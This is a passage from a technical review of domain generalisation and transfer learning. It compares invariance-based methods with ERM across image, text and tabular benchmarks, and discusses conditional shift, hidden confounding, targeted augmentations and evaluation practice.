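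The learner can also take the stable part of the model from the source data and fit only the unstable part to the target data. In the running example, this means regressing y − u on v in the target, the regression used earlier to test for conditional shift. Its expected excess risk is 0.5/(n − 2), or 0.06 with ten labels, compared with 0.14 for least squares on both features. The 98 irrelevant features would not change this figure, because the learner already knows from the source data that their weights are zero. This method relies on u and v being independent. If they were correlated, the best weight on u could change too, and the learner would have to refit it.

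### Tests on physical and biological data

Kostin and colleagues tested their procedure on a light tunnel, a laboratory device with a light source, two polarising filters and several sensors. Experimenters can intervene on its parts, and its causal structure is known. They predicted one sensor's reading from other variables. The three source domains had 10,000 samples each, and the target domain came from an intervention that shifted the data strongly. The candidates were all the sets that passed the invariance test across the sources.

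The pooled source model had the highest target error, followed by anchor regression (a method designed for shifts of bounded size) and then by the intersection of the invariant sets. The procedure had a low error with few target labels, and with more labels it also did better than picking the candidate with the lowest loss.

A harder version used photographs from inside the tunnel to predict the brightness of the light source. The candidates were 21 linear models built on the features of CLIP, a pretrained image network. Each was trained by pooled training, IRM or minimisation of the highest source risk on one of the seven non-empty subsets of three source domains. When trained on all three domains, the methods gave nearly the same model, which had a high target error. This matches the theory for sources that vary too little. The procedure avoided negative transfer, while picking the candidate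 with the lowest loss led to it, even though a target-only model was among the candidates.

The third dataset records gene activity in human cells after experimenters suppressed single genes. The invariance test rejected every subset of the nine predictor genes, probably because many unmeasured genes affect the measured ones. The test therefore could not narrow the candidates, and Kostin and colleagues used all 512 subsets.

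These experiments do not test the exact procedure in the theorem. Kostin and colleagues set the thresholds for discarding candidates from an estimate of the noise because this rule performed best, but it need not meet the theorem's conditions. They also averaged the candidates with exponential weights, which lack the high-probability guarantee that the proof uses.

### Merging source and target labels

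A simpler way to use a few target labels is to add them to the source data and train one model on everything. The result depends on how much weight the source receives. Chen and Feng (2026), in *Reweighting for Transfer Classification*, analyse this for two classes. They let each domain cast a vote at every feature value x, equal to the density of x in that domain multiplied by 2P(y = 1|x) − 1. With a total weight of q on the source, the merged data favour the class given by the sign of

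(1 − q) × target vote + q × source vote.

In one of their examples, the features have the same distribution in both domains, and the source vote is always −1/2 times the target vote. If 60% of target examples at some x belong to class 1, for instance, only 45% of source examples there do. The weighted sum of the two votes is (1 − 3q/2) times the target vote, so when the source weight q exceeds 2/3, the merged data favour the wrong class at every x. If every example counts equally, this happens when there are more than twice as many source examples as target examples.

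Merging can do harm even when it flips no decisions. At q = 1/3, the merged vote is half the target vote, so one unit of excess loss on the merged data corresponds to two units in the target. At q = 1/2, it corresponds to four. With 50 target and 1,000 source examples, raising q from 1/3 to 1/2 increases the effective sample size from 75 to 100 but doubles the excess target loss for each unit of excess loss on the merged data.

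In the running example, the best weight for a reversed source is close to zero. With unlimited source data at k = 1 and n target labels at k = −1, that weight is roughly 1/(2n + 1), or about 5% for ten labels. Merging at this weight gives an excess risk only about 5% lower than that of target-only training.

Chen and Feng also calculate how many target labels a source can replace. In their model, the features are uniform in a ball and the boundary between the classes is a flat surface through the centre. The source signal has a component of strength s along the target's direction and a sideways component of size τ, which tilts the source boundary. Up to constants, m source examples are worth

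s²/(1/m + τ²)

target examples. With s = 1 and τ = 0.1, a tilt of about 6 degrees, 1,000 source examples are worth about 91 target examples, and a million are worth about 100. More source data reveals the source boundary more precisely, but it does not reveal the angle between that boundary and the target's.

Their own method does not need s or τ as inputs. It estimates the strength of the source, fits a weighted model, and checks the model's decisions against a separate set of target labels. The model must agree with a target-only estimate everywhere except near the boundary, where target labels alone are not enough to determine the class. If it fails the check, the method returns a target-only model. They prove that the method's error is within a logarithmic factor of the best possible under this statistical model and, for any source, of the target-only rate. They do not give an efficient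 way to run the check.

Weighting examples cannot make full use of a source whose labels are mostly reversed. For one such class of problems, Chen and Feng prove that support vector machines (a standard type of classifier) trained with nonnegative example weights can have an exponentially larger error than the best method. This holds whenever the target sample is at most half the size of the source sample, even if the learner knows about the reversal. In the running example, a learner who knows that k has changed from 1 to −1 can flip the sign of v's coefficient in the source model and get the best target model, u − v/2, without any target labels. Example weights that depend only on the features would leave the source model at u + v/2.

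### Partial invariance

An intermediate penalty, such as Gu and colleagues', keeps part of an unstable feature's weight without modelling how the feature changes. Other methods model the change and can then adapt to an unlabelled target. Goddard and Xiang (2026), in *Partial Invariance for Classification under Structural Causal Models*, consider problems in which the label's mechanism differs between domains, so there may be no useful invariant set. They express the probability of each class given the features as a formula that is the same in every domain, with an input that varies between domains. The input must not involve the label, so that the learner can estimate it from unlabelled target data.

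In their main example, x₁ is a cause of a label with two classes, and the strength of its effect differs between domains. Another feature, x₂, depends on x₁ and the label in the same way everywhere. Its mean is g₁(x₁) in class 1 and g₂(x₁) in class 2, and the learner estimates both functions from the sources. In the target, the mean of x₂ given x₁ is an average of g₁ and g₂, weighted by the class probabilities, so

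P(class 1 | x₁) = (E[x₂|x₁] − g₂(x₁)) / (g₁(x₁) − g₂(x₁)).

If g₁ is 3 and g₂ is 1, and the target mean of x₂ is 2.5 at some value of x₁, then the probability of class 1 at that value is 0.75. This calculation resembles the label-shift correction of Lipton and colleagues, applied separately at each value of x₁.

The method assumes that at least one effect of the label is stable in this sense and has different means in the two classes. With three classes, the example needs a second such effect. Goddard and Xiang prove a bound on the target error that depends on how far the data depart from this assumption, on estimation error and on sample size. They also report that the method has lower error than standard and invariance-based methods on light-tunnel data.

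### Modelling how domains differ

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Chaos Is a LADDER*, use the differences between domains to predict how the label relates to the features in a new domain. Their method, LADDER, learns two representations of each input, one of its content, such as the animal in a photograph, and one of its style, such as the lighting or habitat. It trains a separate classifier on the content for each source domain. Given unlabelled target data, it finds the source domains whose style distributions are closest to the target's and averages their classifiers, giving more weight to closer domains.

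This requires domains with similar styles to have similar rules for the label. Jiang and colleagues assume that the difference between two domains' rules is at most a constant times the distance between their style distributions. They then bound the error in the target classifier's weights by the sum of three errors, which come from fitting the source classifiers, from estimating the styles, and from the remaining distance between the target and its nearest sources. With K neighbours among E source domains, the third error is of order (K/E)^(1/r), where r is the number of dimensions along which styles vary. For 5 neighbours out of 100, this is 0.05 if r = 1 and 0.55 if r = 5, so the method may need very many source domains.

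They also prove that pooled training has a positive average excess risk in a linear version of this model, even when the classifier receives the style as an input. A linear classifier can use style only to add a constant to each class's score, whereas the correct rule uses it to change the weights on the content.

In the running example, this approach works if k is always positive, because the variance of v, which is k² + 1, then determines k. A target in which this variance is 5 must have k = 2, so the learner can give v a weight of 0.4 and reach a risk of 0.2 without any target labels, compared with 1 for the invariant predictor. If k can be negative, k = −2 gives the same feature distribution, and in that case a weight of 0.4 leads to a risk of 3.4.

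In *Hedging on the Frontier*, Wegel, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2026) assume that if one model is at least as good as another on every source task, it is also at least as good on the target. This is an assumption about the models instead of the data. It lets the learner discard every model that another one beats on all the sources, and use its few target labels to choose among the rest. The assumption always holds if the target is a mixture of the sources. They found that it held only approximately in two large collections of benchmark results for language and vision-language models.

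Discarding a model because it has a higher risk in every source can lead to the wrong choice when k changes sign in the target. With sources at k = 1 and k = 0.5, the model u + v/2 has a lower risk than u in both, so the learner would discard u before seeing any target labels, although u is better at k = −1.

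## What experiments on real data show

ERM is hard to beat on most of the datasets that researchers use to study domain shift. We would expect it to do badly on them if reversals like the one from k = 1 to k = −1 were common.

### ERM on the standard benchmarks

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020), by Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, introduced DomainBed, a collection of seven image datasets with code that tunes and evaluates every method in the same way. They compared nine methods, including IRM and several kinds of feature matching, and found that carefully tuned ERM matched the rest.

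One of the datasets, PACS, contains seven kinds of object in four styles: photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches. A model trains on three styles and classifies pictures in the fourth, and the score is the average over the four choices of target style. The first column of the table gives DomainBed's scores, which *Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions* (2026) reprints. The second column gives the scores in *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts*.

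| Method | DomainBed | 2026 paper |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 85.5% | 83.8% |
| IRM | 83.5% | 81.1% |
| MMD (feature matching) | 84.6% | 81.4% |
| CORAL (feature matching) | 86.2% | 83.5% |
| Fishr (gradient matching across domains) | | 85.5% |
| SAGM (search for a flat minimum of the loss) | | 86.4% |

IRM scores at least two points below ERM in both columns. In the newer results, more than half of this gap comes from sketches, where IRM scores 71.1% and ERM scores 77.1%. CORAL is slightly better than ERM in one column and slightly worse in the other. Two newer methods beat ERM, but Fishr's 1.7-point lead is no larger than the difference between ERM's own two scores.

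The pattern is similar outside image classification. *Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition* (2026) compares training objectives in two settings. In one, no alternative was significantly better than ERM and several were significantly worse. In the other, no method differed significantly from ERM. The strongest competitor, an ERM variant called ERM++, was 0.8 points ahead of ERM on average and beat it in 52.9% of runs.

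Better pretrained networks leave even less to gain on PACS. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) trains linear classifiers on the features of CLIP (posterior drift is another name for conditional shift). With a large version of CLIP, pooled training reaches 98.6%. Describing each picture's style to the classifier, for example as "a pencil sketch", does not change this score. With a smaller version, the same information raises the score from 96.7% to 96.8%. If the relation between CLIP's features and the label changed much between styles, knowing the style should have helped more.

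### Causes against all available features

Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, tested one popular form of the invariance idea on 16 classification tasks, using tabular data on health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. They sorted the features in each task by their likely causal relation to the label. In the diabetes prediction task, where the domains are racial groups, they classified education and past smoking as causes, high blood pressure as an effect, and obesity as only "arguably causal", because diabetes treatment can also lead to weight gain.

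For each set of features, the researchers tuned each learning method over 50 trials and selected models by their accuracy on held-out source data. The main results come from 42,000 trained models. In all 16 tasks, models with all the features had the highest accuracy, within error bars, in both source and target. In seven tasks, models that used only causes did little more than predict the majority label. They also lost at least as much accuracy between source and target as models with all the features.

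Adding effects of the label to the causes improved target accuracy in all five tasks where Nastl and Hardt had identified effects, even though effects alone did extremely badly on two of the five targets.

Comparing causes with all features tests only one invariant set, and often a weak one, because it leaves out the label's stable effects, as in the skin cancer example. Some causal sets were also very small. In two hospital tasks, Nastl and Hardt compared five causes with 7,491 features.

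This objection does not explain the results for methods that can keep stable effects. Nastl and Hardt ran IRM and four related methods on the eight tasks with enough source domains, and none outperformed standard models trained on the arguably causal features. They also ran invariant causal prediction on six tasks, and it found causes in only one.

The researchers also tried 500 random subsets of features per task. The few that did significantly better than the full set were all in one task, predicting whether a student answers a question correctly. Each of these subsets left out the skill that the question tests, even though that skill is clearly a cause of the answer.

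In *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025) replied to Nastl and Hardt by examining how each feature's relation to the label changed in three of the tasks. The relation changed most for many of the supposed causes, including race and place of birth in the income prediction task, and hardly changed for many other features. They conclude that Nastl and Hardt either misclassified the supposed causes or missed confounders.

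Their reply includes a simulation in which y = ax + b′r + noise in the source and the sign of b reverses in the target. A model that uses only x then does better than one that also uses r, but it does worse without the reversal. They call x causal and r non-causal, but the equation generates the label from both, so the simulation shows the value of leaving out unstable features, whatever their causal role. The reply is a good explanation but gives little help with choosing features in practice, since Nastl and Hardt consulted research in each field and still chose features whose relation to the label was unstable.

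### Hidden confounding as an explanation

*When Shift Happens* (2025) attributes both the strength of ERM and the advantage of using all features to hidden confounders whose distribution differs between domains. A feature that is neither a cause nor an effect of the label can then improve predictions by carrying information about the confounder.

A simplified case shows how. Suppose y = x + h, where the learner observes x but not h, and h affects only y and one other feature, p. The hidden factor h has variance 1 and a mean of 0 in the source and t in the target. A model that uses only x has a target risk of 1 + t². Now add p, which measures h with independent error of variance 1/4. The model that minimises source risk is then x + 0.8p, and its target risk is 0.2 + 0.04t². At t = 2, the risks are 5 without p and 0.36 with it. Although p does not cause y, leaving it out makes the model much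 more sensitive to the shift.

In their ICLR 2026 slides, *When Shifts Happen — Confounding is to Blame*, Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues report accuracies for the feature sets defined by Nastl and Hardt. XGBoost combines many decision trees, group DRO minimises the highest risk over groups, and VREx penalises differences in risk between source domains.

| Method | Target accuracy, causes only | Target accuracy, all features | Source accuracy, all features |
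|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 69.9% | 77.0% | 85.2% |
| Plain neural network | 69.7% | 73.3% | 83.6% |
| Group DRO | 69.6% | 72.3% | 78.4% |
| IRM | 61.2% | 64.9% | 71.2% |
| VREx | 56.6% | 63.1% | 59.7% |

Every method did better in the target domain when it used all the features. IRM's accuracy fell by only 6.3 points from source to target, compared with 8.2 for XGBoost, but IRM started 14 points lower, so a small drop alone is a poor measure of success. IRM and VREx fit even the source data badly, which suggests that their penalties may have been too strong or their training may have failed. Either way, these results are better evidence of how the methods perform in practice than of how the invariant predictor would perform.

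### Whether the benchmarks contain a harmful shift

On many benchmarks, higher source accuracy goes with higher target accuracy across a large number of models, a pattern called accuracy on the line. Some researchers took this as evidence that harmful reliance on unstable features is rare. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that these benchmarks lack the kind of shift that would reveal such reliance.

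The running example shows why the pattern is uninformative. Take the models u + bv and a source with k = 1. As b rises from 0 to 0.4, the source risk falls from 1 to 0.52. In a target with k = 2, the risk also falls, from 1 to 0.2, so models that do better on the source also do better on the target. In a target with k = −1, the risk rises from 1 to 2.12. Every model with b > 0 relies on v, but this raises the risk only in the second target.

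Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025), an account of this work, describes a model trained to recognise collapsed lungs in images. The model learned to rely on the chest tube that doctors insert after the diagnosis. Such a model would do well on new images of treated patients but fail on images of untreated patients, who most need the diagnosis. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues examined datasets from DomainBed and another collection, WILDS, and found accuracy on the line in most of them.

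*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* recommends giving priority to benchmarks without accuracy on the line, the pattern in which models with higher source accuracy also tend to have higher target accuracy. This makes sense for comparing methods under a harmful shift, but would be a bad way to estimate how often such shifts occur, because it selects datasets where good source accuracy does not carry over. The paper also suggests looking for natural interventions, such as a pandemic. That is a better basis for choosing a dataset because it depends on how the data arose rather than on which models did well.

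An average over the whole target can also hide a harmful shift. Suppose three quarters of the target has k = 2 and one quarter has k = −1. Raising b from 0 to 0.3 lowers the average target risk from 1 to 0.63 but increases the risk in the smaller group from 1 to 1.78.

Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, looked for such groups in real benchmarks. They trained between 710 and 4,200 models per dataset and recorded which target examples each model classified correctly. They then used an optimisation procedure to select the examples on which source and target accuracy had the most negative correlation across models. To avoid fitting the selection to particular models, they measured the final correlation on models the procedure had not used. The table gives the largest subset they found with a correlation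 of −0.3 or lower.

| Dataset | Task | Size of subset | Share of target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | Detect any abnormal finding | 55,000 | 77% |
| CivilComments | Detect toxic comments | 25,000 | 47% |
| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | Detect tumours in tissue | 60,000 | 41% |
| VLCS | Recognise objects | 800 | 30% |
| TerraIncognita | Recognise animals | 1,500 | 25% |
| PACS | Recognise objects | 250 | 6% |

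For the chest X-rays, the correlation is 0.86 over the whole target and −0.60 in the subset. The effect of improving the model must therefore be at least three times as large per image in the remaining 23% as in the subset to make the overall correlation positive. Random subsets of the same size still had a strong positive correlation.

A negative correlation does not prove that the models used an unstable feature. Wrong target labels would produce the same pattern, because better models disagree with them more often. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues point out that the most frequently misclassified examples show only a weak correlation, so general difficulty is not the explanation. Wrong labels could still account for a subset as small as the one in PACS, but probably not for 77% of the X-rays. Some of the subsets also have recognisable content. In TerraIncognita, they contain partly hidden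 bobcats and infrared pictures, while the excluded images show centred bobcats in daylight.

A benchmark's purpose affects how much conditional shift it contains. *NICO++* (2023) measures covariate and conditional shift in nine image datasets, and presents its own dataset's low conditional shift and high covariate shift as an advantage. This combination is reasonable for testing whether a model recognises familiar objects in new surroundings, but it makes the dataset a poor test of methods designed to handle conditional shift.

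The 2024 paper *Understanding Domain Generalization* shows that label noise makes ERM rely more on spurious features when the sample is finite. In its synthetic experiments, domain generalisation methods resisted this effect. ERM may therefore rely less on spurious features when trained on a benchmark with carefully checked labels than when trained on ordinary data.

### Tabular data have the shift but often lack a remedy

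The argument about missing shifts is less convincing for tables, because conditional shift was the most common kind in WhyShift, the study of tabular data by Liu, Wang and colleagues. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) offers the plausible explanation that people label the same picture consistently wherever it comes from, whereas tables often omit variables that affect the label. The paper examines 7,650 pairs of source and target regions in three US census datasets.

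*Data Curation Matters* (2025) cites WhyShift as finding that robust optimisation and invariant learning often underperform on real tabular data. This is probably because a missing variable can make every useful set of features unstable, which leaves an invariance penalty with no set that is both useful and stable to select. In the gene data of Kostin and colleagues, the invariance test rejected every subset.

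So ERM's good record has at least two explanations. In many image benchmarks, the unstable features do little harm in the target domain. In many tabular datasets, they do harm, but the stable features that could replace them are weak predictors or do not exist.

### Targeted augmentations

The best evidence for removing unstable features comes from work in which people knew which features to remove. *Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations* (Gao, Sagawa and colleagues, 2023) studies features that vary between domains but still help prediction in all of them. For example, the background of a camera trap image shows whether the camera is in a savanna or a forest, which helps to identify animals in any location. The paper's targeted augmentations preserve such features and randomise those that vary between domains but do not help everywhere, such as the position of a particular tree.

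Their linear analysis assumes unlimited samples from each of D training domains. Each domain has its own mean for each of p domain-dependent features. A few of these means affect the label, and the rest, which belong to the spurious features, are related to it only by chance, because D is small. Let L be the extra risk from ignoring all p features. If D < p, training without augmentation has an expected excess risk over the best linear model of at least L(1 − D/p). Augmentation that randomises all p features has an excess risk of exactly L, however large D is. Randomising only the spurious ones reduces this to order L(log D)/D once D is large enough. With 5 useful features, 500 spurious ones, 200 domains and means that vary ten times as much between domains as the features do within them, the excess risk is at least 0.60L without augmentation and at most about 0.06L when only the spurious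 features are randomised. More samples from the same domains would not close this gap, because the analysis already assumes unlimited samples.

The researchers tested the idea on three datasets. In iWildCam, they pasted animals onto backgrounds from other cameras that had also recorded the species. In Camelyon17, a set of tissue slides from several hospitals, they varied the colour of the stain. In BirdCalls, they pasted bird calls onto recordings from the same region and varied the volume. Macro F1 is the average across species of a score that combines missed and false identifications.

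| Dataset and measure | Best competing method | Pasting onto any background | Targeted augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam, macro F1 | 33.3% | 34.7% | 36.5% |
| Camelyon17, accuracy | 75.3% | not applicable | 90.5% |
| BirdCalls, macro F1 | 31.8% | 33.7% | 37.8% |

Without augmentation, the scores were 30.2% on iWildCam and 27.8% on BirdCalls. The competing methods included IRM, two kinds of feature matching and generic alterations such as random contrast changes. On iWildCam, most of the methods that enforce invariance did worse than no augmentation. The middle column shows that removing useful information about habitat lowered the scores by 1.8 points on iWildCam and 4.1 on BirdCalls.

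This is ordinary ERM on augmented data, without a consistency penalty, so the experiments are better evidence for altering the right features than for any particular way of enforcing invariance. The improvement is also smaller when the network is better to begin with. When Gao and colleagues fine-tuned a large version of CLIP on the same data, targeted augmentation raised accuracy on Camelyon17 from 96.0% to 97.1% and macro F1 on iWildCam from 43.5% to 45.5%. CLIP without targeted augmentation was already better than the smaller networks with it.

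### Too much invariance

A penalty can also make a model discard stable features. In *DivIL*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) call this over-invariance. They define an over-invariant feature as a part of the invariant features that predicts the label as well as all of them together in training, but not in the target domain. For example, if every camel in the training pictures has both a visible hump and a long neck, a model needs only one of these to recognise camels. If it learns only the hump, it will fail on camels whose humps are hidden by a saddle.

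In a synthetic test, networks received eight invariant features with different amounts of noise. With both IRM and VREx, the learned representation responded much less to some groups of features than to others. This shows that the methods are selective, but not that their selectivity reduces accuracy. Each feature has a mean of 10 or −10 depending on the class, and the noise in four of the eight has a standard deviation of 1 or less. Any one of those four determines the label almost perfectly, so a model can ignore the other seven without losing accuracy. ERM might well be selective in the same way.

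Their remedy, DivIL, masks part of the representation and adds contrastive learning, which trains the representation to recognise altered copies of the same sample without using labels. They report that DivIL improves existing invariance methods across 12 datasets of images, text and graphs. Contrastive learning could also help for other reasons, so the improvement is only indirect evidence of over-invariance. Gao and colleagues' experiments provide more direct evidence, because performance fell when they randomised habitat as well, and the two versions of the augmentation differ in little else.

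Enforcing the wrong kind of invariance may be worse than enforcing too much. *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026) tests this on Colored MNIST, a dataset of red or green handwritten digits, where the task is to tell 0–4 from 5–9. Colour agrees with the label for 90% and 80% of the digits in the two source domains, but for only 10% in the target. ERM classifies 27.2% of target digits correctly, and IRM does worse because it enforces an invariance that does not fit how the data were generated. The paper's method first infers the causal structure, which it gets right in 92% of runs, and reaches 45.2% accuracy on the target.

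That is 18 points better, but guessing would be right about half the time. Even the best of these models relies on colour to some extent. Another method, CIRCE, used a fixed penalty to encourage the correct invariance but failed to overcome the colour shortcut within the same training budget, so knowing the right constraint is not enough if the optimisation cannot enforce it.

### A shortcut in text

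*Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) shows the same trade-off in text classification. In one of its datasets, a cue about an actor correlates with the label during training. The test texts contain no cue, a cue that agrees with the label as in training, or one that contradicts it.

| Test texts | ERM | IRM |
|---|---|---|
| No cue | 75.9% | 71.6% |
| Cue agrees with the label | 87.0% | 72.6% |
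| Cue contradicts the label | 57.4% | 67.1% |

IRM makes the model much less dependent on the cue, and this time it clearly improves accuracy where the theory predicts it should, on texts where the cue contradicts the label. Accuracy falls by 4.3 points on texts without the cue and by 14.4 points on texts where the cue helps. The simple average over the three conditions is 73.4% for ERM and 70.4% for IRM, so ERM would look better in a study that reported only this average. If every text contained a cue, IRM would be more accurate overall only if the cue contradicted the label in more than about 60% of them.

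A weaker penalty gives a better compromise. With λ = 10, the average gap between texts with no cue and those with a contradictory one falls from 18.6 points under ERM to 14.6, and pooled accuracy rises from 73.9% to 74.5%. Of these two changes, only the reduction in the gap exceeds the variation between runs. With λ = 50, the gap falls to 8.2 points and pooled accuracy to 73.2%.

### How to judge a comparison

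A study should first check whether the target contains a conditional shift that hurts the source model. The CIFAR-100 comparison of consistency regularisation with augmented-data ERM had no domain shift. *OoD Bench* (2022) separates datasets with new kinds of input from those, such as Colored MNIST, in which a correlation with the label changes. A method that does well on one kind may not help on the other. If labelled target data are available, a simple check for conditional shift is to regress the source model's residuals on the features, as described earlier. Reporting accuracy separately for groups such as the three kinds of text above is more informative than reporting one average. *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms* (Galstyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues, 2022) divides the target error into components, because the total does not show why a method failed.

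How models are selected can determine which method performs best. Validation on source data favours models that use unstable features, as seen with the penalties discussed earlier. Validation on target data avoids this but gives the learner information it would not have in true domain generalisation. For example, *Domain Generalization via Pareto Optimal Gradient Matching* (2025) reports results for models selected on data from the target's distribution. Such results measure adaptation with some target labels, so a fair baseline would be allowed to train on the same labels.

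Some selection rules avoid both problems. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI)* (2022) chooses models by testing for conditional independence in the source data, and finds that this works better than choosing by validation accuracy. The rule's reliability depends on whether the assumption behind the test holds, as the result for IRM on Colored MNIST shows.

Pretraining is a less visible source of target information. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) criticises the standard protocol for having no rule on how pretrained weights may be used. A network pretrained on millions of web images has probably been trained on some sketches, so sketches are hardly an unseen domain. Methods can still be compared if they all start from the same weights, but their scores then give little evidence of how well ERM works on a domain that is really new.

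Finally, ERM needs the same tuning as its competitors. *Common Principal Component Networks for Domain Generalization* (2026) lists published scores on TerraIncognita of 46.1% for ERM and 56.4% for IB-ERM, which adds a penalty on the information in the representation. When the paper reran both, ERM scored 49.0% and IB-ERM 50.3%. IB-ERM's lead shrank from 10.3 points to 1.3, about the size of the uncertainty in the two scores. On OfficeHome, another DomainBed dataset, ERM scored higher in the rerun, with 67.1% against 65.6%.
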